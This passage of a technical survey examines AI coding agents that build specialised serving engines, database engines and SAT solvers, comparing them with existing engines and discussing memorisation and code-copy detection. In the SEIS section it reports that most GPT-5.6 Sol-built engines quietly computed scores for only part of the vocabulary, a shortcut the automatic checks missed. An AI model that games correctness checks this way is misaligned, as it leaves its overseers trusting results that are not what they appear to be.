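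In the speech task, the plug-in made Moonshine run on vLLM but gave it no way to keep the encoder's output for each audio stream, so it repeated work on sound it had already processed. The agents' first working version ran at 0.84 times the plug-in's speed. It reached 1.69 times after they added a paged cache for each stream and recorded the GPU work for replay. This is a fair measure of how much speed an operator loses by wrapping vLLM in this way, but a weaker guide to what vLLM's own developers could achieve by supporting the model properly.

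The speech ratio also depends heavily on the length of the audio pieces each client sends. With one-second pieces, the agents' system took 731 milliseconds to produce the first text and the plug-in took 773, a ratio of 1.06. With two-second pieces, they took 708 and 5,786 milliseconds, a ratio of 8.17. The ratio rose almost entirely because the plug-in became slower.

On the MacBook, the agents cut the JSON task from 22.1 seconds to 16.9 by adding a library that enforces the output format, which mlx_lm can't do. Speculative decoding then cut it to 9.3 seconds, and a larger prefill chunk to 8.6. Speculative decoding saved the most time, and mlx_lm already supports it, but the baseline didn't use it. If the baseline had included a draft model, the agents' overall speedup would probably have been much smaller than 2.6 times.

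The image-generation baseline was research code, which people usually write to show that a model works rather than to serve it quickly. On the MacBook, the agents got 2.4 times its speed by moving the model to Apple's machine-learning framework and removing a redundant step, and 3.5 times by caching repeated work. The rest of the speedup came from an approximation. Show-o2 refines an image over several steps, and at each step it normally runs both with and without the user's prompt and combines the results. The agents' version reuses an earlier no-prompt result for 15 of every 16 steps, and the correctness check allows the small differences this makes. Anyone could add the same shortcut to the research code. On the H100, latency fell from 873 to 687 milliseconds, which is only 1.27 times the research code's speed. Much of the larger gain on the MacBook probably came from how badly the research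 code suited Apple's hardware.

A better baseline could have reduced the ratio in all of these cases. VibeServe measured this reduction in one further case, on an AMD machine, where a lead of 2.33 times over SGLang fell to 1.37 times once agents had equal time to improve SGLang itself.

### Databases built for a fixed set of queries

Databases offer a test outside model serving. Many companies run the same analytical queries every day with only the dates or product names changed, while general engines must be ready for any query on any table. Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Bespoke OLAP*, had agents write a new engine for each such workload. (OLAP, online analytical processing, means queries that summarise large amounts of data.)

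The user first commits to a "contract", which fixes the tables, the data and a list of query templates, with the range of values that can fill each blank. The agent then studies the data and plans how to store it before writing any code, because a change to the storage affects every query. It decides how to sort each table, how to encode each column and which results to compute in advance. Next it writes the code that loads the data and one function per template, and checks the answers against DuckDB, a widely used open-source engine, for many different values. It optimises for speed only after these checks.

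These reductions in running time come from two test workloads run on a single processor core. TPC-H is a standard industry benchmark, and CEB uses real data about films. Umbra is a research engine that compiles each query into machine code.

| Baseline | TPC-H | CEB |
|---|---|---|
| DuckDB | 11.17 times lower | 45.33 times lower |
| Umbra | 7.24 times lower | 9.56 times lower |

One TPC-H query adds up sales for all items shipped before a certain date, grouped by two status columns. The agent stored the sales table already divided into those groups and sorted each group by shipping date, a layout no one would choose without knowing the query. The engine finds the cut-off date in each group with a quick search and sums everything before it, whereas a general engine would scan the table and group the rows.

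Wehrstein and colleagues also measured how much the storage contributes. When they made the agent use a plain column-by-column layout, its query-specific code still beat DuckDB by a factor of 5.18 on TPC-H and 8.09 on CEB. When the agent designed its own storage, the factors in this test rose to 12.35 and 51.40. This is better evidence of specialisation than the headline ratios, because the two setups differ only in whether the agent could fit the storage to the workload.

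The headline figures need some qualification. With many processor threads, which is how people normally run these engines, the lead over Umbra on CEB falls from 9.56 to 1.87, though on TPC-H it stays at 6.12. The researchers left out one CEB query because DuckDB's times for it varied wildly. A database administrator who knew the queries could also sort DuckDB's tables or store some results in advance, but the study doesn't report a baseline tuned this way.

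Queries outside the contract go to a general engine. The pipeline requires that the specialised storage can always be turned back into ordinary tables, which DuckDB can search at roughly its usual speed, so the specialised engine supplements the general one. If the workload changes permanently, the agents can build another engine. Wehrstein and colleagues list costs of $276 for the TPC-H engine and $303 for the CEB one, with 10 to 30 hours of waiting, although they also say that building another engine costs "a few dollars".

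In *GenDB*, Lao and Trummer (2026) go further and have agents write a separate program for every query. On five TPC-H queries, these programs took 214 milliseconds in total, compared with 594 for DuckDB and 590 for Umbra, which makes them about 2.8 times as fast as either engine. They also ran the other engines with the indexes GenDB had designed, which removes one possible source of unfairness, and GenDB was fastest on every query.

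Lao and Trummer were concerned that language models have seen many published ways to speed up TPC-H, so they made a second benchmark from company financial filings that database researchers rarely use. GenDB's lead grew on this benchmark, to 5.0 times over DuckDB and 3.9 times over Umbra, so the agents evidently didn't depend on remembered TPC-H solutions. The larger lead may also reflect the baselines, since database developers have spent years tuning for TPC-H but haven't tuned for the new queries. A single agent working without the researchers' hints took 1,325 milliseconds on the new benchmark, about the same as Umbra, which means much of the gain depends on how Lao and Trummer organised the work. *Demonstrating GenDB* (2026) describes a later version that writes one program per query template, which is closer to the contract in Bespoke OLAP.

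### What remains against strong baselines

Gains are much smaller where experts have already worked hard on the same problem. In *ForgeSystem* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote megakernels for particular models and batch sizes. A megakernel is a single GPU program that carries out a whole decode step. Across 13 configurations, the megakernels averaged 1.21 times the speed of a tuned SGLang, and 1.11 times once the researchers put them into a working server. For individual GPU routines, the agents' code averaged 1.016 times the speed of expert libraries.

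The measured speedup of one of the megakernels depends heavily on the choice of baseline. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was 1.84 times as fast as llama.cpp, 1.50 times as fast as vLLM and 1.37 times as fast as SGLang, but about 1% slower than a megakernel written by human experts.

He and colleagues also found evidence that reusing a baseline sacrifices more performance on unusual workloads. In training software, their agents beat the standard framework by only 5 to 9% for ordinary models on the H100. The gain was 18% for a mixture-of-experts model, and 16% and 33% for two models on Huawei's Ascend chips. These gains would save significant money in large-scale training, but they are far from 5.95 or 45.33.

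Strong baselines don't always shrink the gain. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false values can make a logical formula true. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had agents write solvers from scratch for 189 families of formulas. The baseline for each family was whichever of the last four winners of the annual SAT solver competition, held since 2002, did best on the training examples. Solvers were scored on running time plus a penalty for unsolved formulas. On formulas the agents had not seen, the specialised solvers scored 12 times better than the baseline on average, or 5 times better when the time to check their answers was included.

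The agents often recognised what a formula represented and switched to an existing method that suited it. They invented no new algorithms. One family of formulas encodes placing rooks on a chessboard, and its solver shows that no solution exists by counting rooks and rows. A general solver isn't built for chessboard problems, so it has to search. Because the gain comes from a fact about the workload, a better general solver doesn't remove it.

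The results varied widely, though, and the specialised solvers lost to the baseline in 36% of families. When Green and colleagues put specialised solvers into five real systems, such as circuit and software checkers, the solvers beat the existing tools on new problems in only two. One reason is that some of these systems already had a specialised solver that their developers wrote.

### When does the saving cover the cost?

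He et al.'s rule is to build a specialised system when its lifetime benefit exceeds the total cost of building, checking and maintaining it. The benefit is only what the system saves compared with whatever would otherwise do the job.

In VibeServe's shared-prefix case, the run cost about $232 in model usage and GPU time at list prices, and an L4 rents for $0.80 an hour. At 3.45 times the throughput, one hour on the new system replaces 3.45 hours on vLLM and saves $1.96. By this rough calculation, the system would pay for itself after about 118 hours, or five days of continuous use, excluding maintenance and the time someone spent preparing the benchmark and the correctness check.

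The five-day figure holds only if the alternative is unmodified vLLM. If an agent could fix vLLM's snapshot placement for less than $232, the new system would have to beat the repaired vLLM, and the saving might never cover the new system's cost.

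## Does starting from an existing engine hold an agent back?

To find out whether an agent could have repaired vLLM for less than the cost of building a new engine, we need to compare a run that starts from an existing engine with an otherwise identical run that starts from scratch. Kamahori and colleagues report five such pairs in the later version of their paper.

The two pairs on AMD hardware come close to this design, and the new engine won both, by 69% and 37%. In the other three pairs, the runs differ in more than their starting code.

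| Model and machine | Seed | Seeded run | From-scratch run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, four MI250 cards | SGLang | 815 tokens per second | 1,375 tokens per second |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, four MI300A chips | SGLang | 1,637 tokens per second | 2,242 tokens per second |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B, L4 | vLLM | 86 tokens per second | 70 for the original system, 109 to 152 in three repeats |
| Moonshine speech model, L4 | vLLM | 268 ms to first text, with 4 streams | 118 to 221 ms in three repeats, with 32 streams |
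| Show-o2 image model, H100 | vLLM-Omni | 325 ms per image, with 4 refinement steps | 687 ms per image, with 20 refinement steps |

### Qwen3.6-35B on MI250 cards

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B combines recurrent layers, like those in Olmo-Hybrid, with a mixture of experts. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had to serve recorded traffic from coding agents as fast as they could on one machine with eight GPUs. The seeded agents first had to port SGLang to those GPUs.

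The seeded run led early on, but about 25 hours after the first measurement in either run, the new engine had reached 1,375 tokens per second and the improved SGLang 815. Nearly all of the difference was in decode. The median time to first token was 76 milliseconds on the new engine and 84 on SGLang, while the median time per output token was 3.1 milliseconds on the new engine and 6.6 on SGLang.

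The seeded agents doubled SGLang's throughput from an early 408 tokens per second. In one of their best changes, they used five lines of code to turn on a feature that records the GPU work of prefill and replays it, which SGLang had switched off on AMD hardware. This cut median TTFT from 143 to 113 milliseconds. The agents also wrote faster routines for small batches and for the recurrent layers. They added about 4,100 lines to SGLang, whereas the new engine has about 14,000.

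Both runs had the same amount of time, but the agents on the new engine used more tokens. They read 1.7 billion and wrote 9.6 million, compared with 0.75 billion and 3.5 million for the seeded agents. Including GPU time, the new engine cost $1,348 and the improved SGLang $980. Some of the new engine's lead may therefore come from the extra work its agents did. The seeded agents may have used fewer tokens because SGLang's code slowed them down, which would be a drawback of starting from it, or because they ran out of promising ideas.

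### Why changes across components stalled

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, each of which usually carries out one operation. Each kernel reads its inputs from the GPU's memory and writes its result back for the next kernel to read. When only a few requests are in progress, the operations are so small that much of the time is spent reading and writing memory and starting kernels. Engineers reduce this overhead by fusing several kernels into one.

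The new engine originally ran dozens of kernels per model layer during decode. Its agents merged them into about ten, covering the layer from the normalisation at the start to the experts at the end. The time for one decode step with two requests fell from 27 to 11.5 milliseconds.

SGLang builds a layer from components with separate code for linear layers, experts, recurrent layers, adding results across GPUs, and recording GPU work. A fused layer has to replace all of them. The seeded agents mostly fused kernels in pairs, and each pair raised throughput by 6 to 7%. Late in the run, they completed the first stage of a larger kernel, which covered the experts and the step that chooses among them. This cut the number of kernels per decode step from 868 to 458 and raised throughput from 673 to 761 tokens per second. Tuning then raised it to 815. These agents began the same redesign, but later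 and in pieces. They also prototyped other changes that spanned several operations, but none of these changes made the full server faster.

Speculative decoding is harder for this model than for an ordinary one, because the engine can't remove a rejected guess from the state of a recurrent layer. The agents on the new engine solved this by keeping two copies of the state for each request. The engine writes the state that includes the guess to the spare copy and switches to that copy only if it accepts the guess.

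Whether this pays depends on two numbers. If the engine guesses one token per step and accepts a share *a* of its guesses, it produces 1 + *a* tokens per step on average. If a step that also checks a guess takes *c* times as long as an ordinary step, then

speedup = (1 + *a*) / *c*

On the new engine, *c* was about 1.25 and throughput rose by about 40%, which implies that the engine accepted roughly three guesses in four. The seeded agents tried twice to add speculative decoding to SGLang and failed both times. Their first version gave different outputs on repeated runs, and fixing that cancelled the gain. In the second, *c* was 2.6. With one guess per step, that would slow a server down even if it accepted every guess, because throughput would be only 2/2.6, or 0.77, times the original. The new engine ran the same model on the same machine, so the higher *c* must have come from how the software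 checked guesses. Kamahori and colleagues list the parts of SGLang that this change touches: the memory pool for recurrent states, the recurrent kernels for each type of hardware, the rule for accepting guesses, and the recording of the guessing steps.

The agents on the new engine also changed how it schedules work. They made it process each batch of new prompt text in one pass rather than in fixed pieces, which cut median TTFT from 346 to 224 milliseconds. They also let the number of guessed tokens vary, up to seven at a time, which raised throughput by a further 16%. The seeded agents adjusted SGLang's routing and cache settings, but their plans contain no comparable change to scheduling. In SGLang, all workloads share the scheduler that handles these decisions.

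Each of these changes has to work in several places at once before it brings any benefit. An agent that improves one kernel can measure the gain the same hour. An agent that has changed the memory pool but not yet the kernels that use it has no gain to measure, and may have a broken server.

Two benchmarks built from the code of existing engines suggest that agents have this trouble more generally. *SWE-Serve* (2026) has 53 tasks based on recent changes to SGLang, many of which need coordinated edits to several parts of the engine. On the 19 tasks that include a test with a running model, 69.4% of agents' patches passed all the other tests, but only 45.9% passed that one as well. About a third of the patches that passed the other tests therefore failed with a running model. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 54 optimisation tasks from vLLM and SGLang. The agents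 often identified the right bottleneck but failed to produce a working fix. Those results date from February 2026, and newer agents may do better. Neither benchmark compares working in an existing engine with starting from an empty repository, so they show only that such changes are difficult in a large engine.

### Qwen3.5-397B on MI300A chips

The second AMD campaign used a model about eleven times as large, on a machine with four MI300A chips. The workload was chats of three to six turns, with the whole conversation resent at each turn. The score was goodput, the tokens per second in responses that met set limits on TTFT and TPOT.

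The new engine reached 2,242 tokens per second, which Kamahori and colleagues first reported as 2.33 times the goodput of SGLang. The SGLang in that comparison was already heavily modified. The released version can't run this model on these chips because it has no kernels that can use the model's four-bit expert weights on them. VibeServe's agents had to get it running before they could tune it, and the tuning then added 42%. The 2.33 ratio implies that the tuned version reached about 960 tokens per second. But the tuning run used only 19 hours of machine time and cost about $585, while the new engine used 105 hours and cost about $3,289.

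To make the comparison fair, the researchers ran a new campaign that started from SGLang and also had 105 hours, including porting time. It reached 1,637 tokens per second, which cut the new engine's lead to 1.37 times. The extra time closed just over half of the original gap in tokens per second, so a large part of the new engine's apparent advantage had come from spending more time on it.

The outcome also depends on how long the runs last. The two runs stayed close for about 60 hours, and the one seeded with SGLang was ahead between roughly hours 50 and 72. At hour 61 it had reached 1,305 tokens per second and the new engine about 1,155, so researchers with a 60-hour budget would have concluded that seeding helps. The new engine then improved in several large steps, to about 1,620 at hour 74 and 2,200 at hour 83. The seeded run levelled off at about the same time, between 1,600 and 1,640.

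Kamahori and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to three advantages of the new engine over the seeded one. It adds up partial results from the four chips faster, a step repeated many times per token. It also fuses far more kernels and uses speculative decoding, which the researchers estimate is worth 16 to 20%. As on the MI250 cards, the seeded agents tried twice to add speculative decoding and failed, once on accuracy and once because it brought no speedup.

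The failure to add speculative decoding is weaker evidence against seeding than it appears. In the earlier, cheaper comparison, an earlier version of SGLang used speculative decoding on the same model and type of machine, guessing three tokens at a time. The researchers had switched on SGLang's built-in support with a few launch options, so its design can't have ruled out speculative decoding for the later agents. If speculative decoding had also made the seeded run 16 to 20% faster, the new engine's lead would have been only 1.14 to 1.18 times. Speeds on this hardware vary by about 10% between machines, so a lead of that size from a single pair of runs would be hard to distinguish from chance.

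Other differences do seem to involve SGLang's structure. For example, each new turn of a chat opens with about five fixed formatting tokens. The new engine adds these to decode steps it was already going to run, instead of starting a small separate prefill. This raised goodput by 9.6% on an engine that was already well tuned. Kamahori and colleagues write that the same change in SGLang would mean restructuring how it handles a request from start to finish. That would be laborious, but we can't tell from this whether an agent could do it with more time or a better plan.

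The seeded campaign cost about $2,725. The new engine cost about 20% more and gave 37% more goodput.

### The three smaller comparisons

Seeding seems to have saved time only for the hybrid model. Starting from vLLM, the agents fixed a bug in how it loaded the model's weights, removed a lock that made requests wait for one another, and relied on vLLM's own continuous batching. By round 4 they had reached 76 tokens per second, about the same as the original from-scratch system. Kamahori and colleagues describe this as reaching parity roughly twice as fast. Most of the gain came from making existing features work for this model, and a separate test confirmed that prefix caching caused the speed.

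Three later from-scratch runs on the same workload reached 109, 124 and 152 tokens per second within five rounds, while the seeded run never exceeded 86 in eight. Seeding therefore looked fast only because the first from-scratch run was slow. The later runs also did better in five rounds than the first did in 15, which may reflect improvements to the setup as well as luck. For example, the guides that VibeServe gives its agents change as the project develops.

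The seeded agents started from vLLM 0.26.0, while the paper's software list gives 0.19.1. vLLM's support for hybrid models is recent, so some of the seeded run's speed may also come from work its developers did between the two versions. Running unmodified 0.26.0 on this workload would show how much the agents added.

In the Moonshine case, the agents left their seed, vLLM, almost entirely out of the result. It has no built-in version of this speech model, so they wrote their own code to run the model. Their final system took 268 milliseconds to produce the first text with four audio streams, while the from-scratch repeats took 118 to 221 milliseconds with 32 streams. The from-scratch systems were faster under a heavier load, but this is weak evidence about whether reusing vLLM holds agents back, because none of these systems ran the model on vLLM. The plug-in that adds Moonshine to vLLM,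 which the researchers already had as a baseline, would have been a more useful seed.

The Show-o2 agents used vLLM-Omni for some of the surrounding server but wrote the central computation outside it. They processed only the 4,380 tokens the image needs at each step instead of the full 6,144, which cut the time per image from 510 to 429 milliseconds. Packaging the finished image faster saved another 104 milliseconds. The from-scratch run's speed isn't comparable because it refined each image in 20 steps rather than four. Its benchmark also exchanged raw images to exclude packaging time, whereas faster packaging accounted for more than half of the seeded agents' gain.

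These two cases are still useful evidence of what agents do with a seed that doesn't fit. In both, the agents worked around the existing engine instead of forcing the model into it or giving up.

### SEIS and the redesign of a small engine

*SEIS* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an agent that starts from an existing engine can redesign it. Its agents started from mini-sglang, a deliberately small serving engine that already includes paged memory for the key-value cache, fast attention and recorded GPU work. They had to serve Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, as fast as possible on one H100, handling one request at a time.

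The agents worked in sessions of up to two hours. Each session started with the code and written reports from the one before it, and a full chain had 20 sessions. In some conditions, three chains ran in parallel, and their agents periodically read the other chains' code and reports. An engine carried over to the next session only if its predictions stayed close to those of the original engine and it ended its answers normally, but it didn't have to be faster.

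The best engine differed from the original in 30 files, including those for the kernels, model layers, attention and scheduler. On 100 maths questions with answers of natural length, it produced 1,942 tokens per second, compared with 594 for the original, or 3.27 times as many. It was still 3.08 times as fast with speculative decoding switched off, so most of the gain came from redesigning ordinary decoding. The agents stored the weights as eight-bit integers and fused normalisation and other small operations into the linear-layer kernels. The number of kernel launches per output token fell from 403 to 134. The agents working on the full SGLang found this kind of fusion very difficult.

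A weak starting point doesn't explain the result. Xu and colleagues also tuned vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM for the same task, and the best engine was 2.81 to 3.10 times as fast as these three. The production engines therefore ran at about 630 to 690 tokens per second, only 5 to 16% faster than unmodified mini-sglang. A tiny model answering one request at a time is an unusual workload for all of these engines, so any of them would have left a lot of room for improvement.

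Speculative decoding, which the instructions never mentioned, took the agents much longer than the other changes. An agent first considered it in session 5 of its chain, but no chain had a version that increased speed until session 14. In session 10, an agent in one chain estimated that each checking step would yield 1.9 tokens and take as long as 2.2 ordinary steps. That would have slowed the engine down, so the agent decided against it. The technique increased speed only after better kernels had made checking faster, and the seeded SGLang agents never met that condition on the MI250 cards.

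Mistakes in the agents' notes delayed it further. Several chains wrongly recorded that the rules forbade producing more than one token at a time, and later sessions repeated the claim. Two chains made an off-by-one error in a simulation and estimated about 1.0 tokens per checking step, when the correct figure was 2.30. These delays had nothing to do with mini-sglang's design, and agents starting from an empty repository could make the same errors.

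The rule for keeping an engine helped preserve unfinished work. The chain that produced the best engine had reached 3.19 times the original speed on the development tests by session 17. In session 18 it fell to 2.37 times because its speculative decoding was only half built. In the next session, the agent repaired it and combined it with a design from a neighbouring chain, and the chain ended at 6.28 times. That final score overstates the practical gain because the development tests force answers to a fixed length, and some of the resulting text is very repetitive and so easy to guess. On answers of natural length, speculative decoding added only about 6%.

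The choice of agent also made a large difference. With the same seed and number of sessions, chains using Claude Opus 5 with the full context window ended at 2.88 to 6.28 times the original speed on the development tests, while chains using GPT-5.6 Sol ended at 1.84 to 2.96 times. Nine of the 12 GPT-5.6 Sol engines also saved time by calculating scores for only part of the model's vocabulary, and the automatic checks did not detect this. Xu and colleagues inspected the best engine's code and found that it still calculated scores for the full vocabulary. Its score on held-out maths questions was within about one percentage point of the original's.

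SEIS shows that agents can change many components of an existing engine. It has no from-scratch runs, so it can't show whether agents would have done even better starting from an empty repository.

### Is the problem the seed, or its size and generality?

Agents rebuilt mini-sglang successfully but made slower progress with the full SGLang, which suggests that a large, general engine is harder to redesign than a small one. This is plausible because a small engine has fewer places where a change can go wrong, and an agent can read most of it before starting. In SGLang, a single component may serve dozens of models and several types of hardware.

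But this comparison doesn't settle the question, because the tasks differ in other ways that could each explain some of the gap. Qwen3-0.6B has no experts or recurrent layers, and it ran on one GPU, so the agents never had to coordinate work between chips or restore a recurrent state after a wrong guess. The SEIS agents also served one request at a time on the hardware that mini-sglang was written for, while the agents on the AMD machines had to port SGLang first.

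Agents can also make progress on a large engine when it suits the hardware. *A2Optimizer* (Lee, Jeun and colleagues, 2026) started agents from unmodified vLLM on a server with eight H100s and gave them 24 hours for each of four large models. At the target load, the agents raised throughput per GPU by 12 to 52% over vLLM's recommended settings for each model. In one run on GLM-5.3-Flash, they had 41 changes accepted. The changes covered settings, kernels and the engine's own code, and none required a new engine.

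Those gains are much smaller than in SEIS, but vLLM's recommended settings were already good at that load. When the researchers doubled the load for GLM-5.3-Flash from 32 to 64 simultaneous requests, the original setup fell from 81.9 to 28.8 tokens per second per GPU, while the agents' version rose from 124.8 to 144.1. The agents' version was then five times as fast. The size of an improvement depends as much on how badly the original suited the task as on how easy it was to change.

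Lee and colleagues also found that agents were held back by slow testing, which has little to do with the structure of the code. Testing one change to GLM-5.3-Flash across five levels of load took about 1.3 hours, more than half of it spent starting and warming up the server. When agents had to test every change this way, only six changes were accepted in 24 hours. A simulator that took over most of the testing raised this to 41. An agent that can test only a dozen or so ideas a day has good reason to prefer small, safe ones. The simulator didn't remove that preference entirely, because the system normally accepts a change only if it improves speed by more than 0.5% at some load. A half-built redesign of the kind that SEIS carried from one session to the next would normally fail this test.

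Agents can also get good results from a very small starting system. On *ServerBench*, they start from a minimal server with almost no optimisation, and the best systems delivered 1.8 to 4.9 times the value per dollar of the strongest existing engine. However, starting from such a minimal server is close to building from scratch, and nobody gave agents equal time to improve the existing engines.

In all five VibeServe pairs, the agents wrote the central part themselves when the seed clearly couldn't run the model, as with Moonshine and Show-o2. When the seed could be made to run the model, they kept its structure and improved the pieces. An agent with a private copy of SGLang can in principle ignore every other model the code supports and write one file that runs the whole of Qwen3.6-35B, while keeping SGLang's web interface and other useful parts. The seeded agents on the MI250 cards moved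 in this direction only late in their run. This may have been because they were reluctant to abandon code that already worked, rather than because anything in the code prevented the change.

Two more runs on the MI250 task would help to separate these explanations. One would start from SGLang with all the code for other models and hardware removed. If it came close to 1,375 tokens per second, SGLang's size and generality would be the main problem. The other would start from the full SGLang and tell the agents to write the model's layers from scratch. If that run reached a similar speed instead, the problem would be the agents' plan, which a sentence of instructions could fix.

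## Is a system written from an empty repository independent of existing engines?

VibeServe's from-scratch agents started without any serving code, but they still had access to much of what the developers of vLLM and SGLang had worked out. Even with an empty repository, an agent can learn about an existing engine from documents in its workspace, the internet, a person's instructions, or its model's training data. The comparisons between seeded and from-scratch runs therefore measure the effect of having an engine's code, but provide little evidence about the effect of knowing how the engine works. In the comparison on the 397-billion-parameter model, both runs used the same library of guides.

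### The library that VibeServe's agents read

That library holds 82 files and about 12,700 lines. According to Kamahori and colleagues, 15 files cover serving algorithms, such as continuous batching and speculative decoding, and 10 cover model families. Another 41 cover hardware platforms, though each run includes only the files for its own platform. The rest cover programming frameworks, tools and existing engines.

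The algorithm files contain the kind of knowledge that engineers usually gain by building and debugging an engine. Each file lists the rules that any correct implementation must follow and includes a table linking symptoms to broken rules. One rule for continuous batching is to admit a new request only when the key-value cache has room for it. If an engine's outputs are right for single requests but wrong for larger batches, the table points to an error in the attention mask. Some files also summarise particular implementations. The one on asynchronous scheduling, for example, describes the schedulers in SGLang and vLLM.

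Only four files in the library map the source code of existing engines, giving the path to components such as the scheduler. The library gives agents outlines and directions but no engine code to paste, and VibeServe doesn't copy the engines' source into the workspace.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the full system matched vLLM at about 10,000 tokens per second by round 30, while agents without the library got stuck at 1,100 after about 35 rounds. The number of rounds therefore doesn't explain the gap. In a 15-round repeat, agents using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7,374 tokens per second with the library and 1,156 without it. The run without it made no progress after round 5.

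Kamahori and colleagues report that agents without the library rediscovered some standard techniques and then spent their time on small parameter changes. Agents in InferenceBench similarly mentioned more techniques than they tested. GPT-5.6 Sol could almost certainly have explained continuous batching without the library. The library seems to have helped the agents choose which large changes were worth making and implement them correctly.

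The test doesn't show how much of this help came from existing engines, because it removed the whole library at once. The library also explains how to use profilers, call libraries of GPU routines, and choose which optimisations to switch on for each type of hardware. Removing only the files drawn from vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM would be more informative. Each result also seems to come from a single run, and other parts of the system mattered too. In the first test, replacing the group of agents with a single agent cut throughput to 617 tokens per second, which was worse than removing the library. In the repeat, removing the library did the most damage of the four changes tested.

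Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 is also the case existing engines handle best, so their developers' knowledge should help most there. The library might matter less on an unusual workload. But it includes material on prefix caching for hybrid models, the main problem in the Olmo-Hybrid task, so we shouldn't assume the agents worked out that solution unaided.

### Borrowed ideas and borrowed code

An agent that has read the library could write new code that follows vLLM's whole design, which is the fourth grade on the scale of reuse. Borrowing one idea is a lesser degree of reuse. In the Olmo-Hybrid task, for example, an agent could take the snapshot mechanism from the library but decide, based on the workload, to save only one snapshot.

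In *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case of an agent borrowing an idea. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The agent got stuck at a sum of 2.57 and failed to look up the best known arrangement on a website. It then found a GitHub issue that reported a score of 2.635977 and described a different method, which adjusts the centres and radii together. The agent rebuilt its solver around this idea and reached 2.619, then after further searching reached 2.63598844, slightly above the best published result.

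A comparison of source code would probably miss this borrowing, because the agent took a formulation of the problem and wrote its own solver. The transcript shows the borrowing, but it also shows that the agent eventually outperformed its source, so the borrowed idea explains the breakthrough but not the whole result.

### What a model can recall from training

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from open-source Python projects. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that many of the tests rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training.

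To check for the second problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed, and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another fix from little more than the task's ID. Every model OpenAI tested could do this for at least some tasks.

These models were answering questions designed to draw out memories, but recall also happens during ordinary work. The hidden tests for one task in Django, a web framework, required a parameter named edit_only, which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

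Withholding files can't stop an agent from reusing designs its model learned in training, because that knowledge is stored in the model's weights. An offline sandbox like the one ServerBench uses stops an agent from downloading vLLM but not from using what it remembers of it. In Epoch AI's test of research ability, GPT-6 Astra had no internet access and still partly reimplemented a published method that was probably in its training data. Telling an agent not to use what it remembers is also unreliable, since a model may not be able to distinguish a remembered design from one it has just worked out.

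OpenAI recommends privately written tests and canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers filter a benchmark out of their training data. These measures protect new benchmarks but do little for vLLM, because its code has been public for years and developers want it in the training data for coding models. Researchers can choose a target that appeared after the model's training cutoff, such as a new chip, but the model will still have learned general techniques from older engines.

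The memories that OpenAI found were only a few lines long, and an agent would need to recall much more to reproduce a serving engine. Dan Blanchard tested recall on a larger scale with chardet, a Python library he maintains that guesses which character encoding a text uses. He asked Claude to describe the library's internals from memory, without searching the web. Claude correctly described how the main components worked and how the library chose between plausible encodings. But it got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several components, and invented names for states that the code identifies only by number.

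If models memorize serving engines in the same way, an agent writing from memory would reproduce vLLM's design much more faithfully than the wording of its code. That kind of copying is the hardest to detect by comparing code.

### How code comparison works

Tools that look for copied code usually begin by turning each program into a sequence of tokens. These aren't the word pieces that language models read. Each token stands for an element of the program, such as an assignment or the start of a loop. Take this short program:

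```
total = 0
for x in items:
    if x > limit:
        total += x
return total
```

Someone copies it, renames every variable and adds a line:

```
s = 0
for item in data:
    if item > cap:
        print(item)
        s += item
return s
```

The two programs become:

- Original: assign, loop, if, assign, end-if, end-loop, return
- Copy: assign, loop, if, call, assign, end-if, end-loop, return

JPlag, a plagiarism detector common in universities, compares such sequences by greedy string tiling. It finds the longest run of tokens that both programs contain, marks those tokens as used, and repeats until no remaining run reaches a minimum length. Here the longest run has four tokens (assign, end-if, end-loop, return), and the next has three (assign, loop, if). With a minimum length of three, JPlag would match seven tokens in each program:

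average similarity = 2 × matched tokens / (tokens in A + tokens in B) = 2 × 7 / (7 + 8) = 93%

Renaming the variables doesn't affect the score, because the tokens don't record names. The extra line does affect it. With a minimum length of four, the second run would no longer count and the score would fall to 2 × 4 / 15, or 53%. Real tools use longer minimums to avoid chance matches, so a copyist can defeat them by adding harmless statements every few lines.

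MOSS, another widely used detector, uses a fingerprinting method called winnowing, which makes it practical to compare one program with a very large collection. It converts every run of *k* tokens into a number, called a hash. It then slides a window of *w* hashes along the sequence and keeps only the smallest hash in each window as part of the program's fingerprint.

Suppose each hash covers *k* = 3 tokens, each window holds *w* = 2 hashes, and the original's hashes are 17, 42, 8, 23 and 31. The smallest values in successive windows are 17, 8, 8 and 23, so the fingerprint is {17, 8, 23}. The copy's hashes are 17, 50, 12, 39, 23 and 31, which give {17, 12, 23}. The programs share two of their three fingerprint values. Winnowing always detects a shared run of at least *w* + *k* − 1 tokens, here four, because a run that long fills a whole window in both programs. The shared run at the start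 is only three tokens long, so it matched by chance.

Both methods still detect copying when whole functions have been moved around, but they miss it when the structure inside the functions has changed. Someone copying a program can replace a loop with a library call, split one function into three, or translate the program into another language, and a language model can do all of this in minutes.

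Both methods also report meaningless matches. When Blanchard compared two versions of chardet with JPlag, the tool matched a list of language codes with an unrelated block of true-or-false settings because both were rows of short values. A fingerprinting tool reported 59% similarity for a three-line starter file of a kind that many Python packages contain.

### The dispute over chardet

Blanchard made these comparisons because he had rewritten chardet with Claude and needed to show that the new version was independent. The old code was under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same licence terms. Those terms had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. He told Claude to start from an empty repository and not to look at the old code. The rewrite took five days, and he released it on 2 March 2026 as version 7.0.0 under the more permissive MIT licence.

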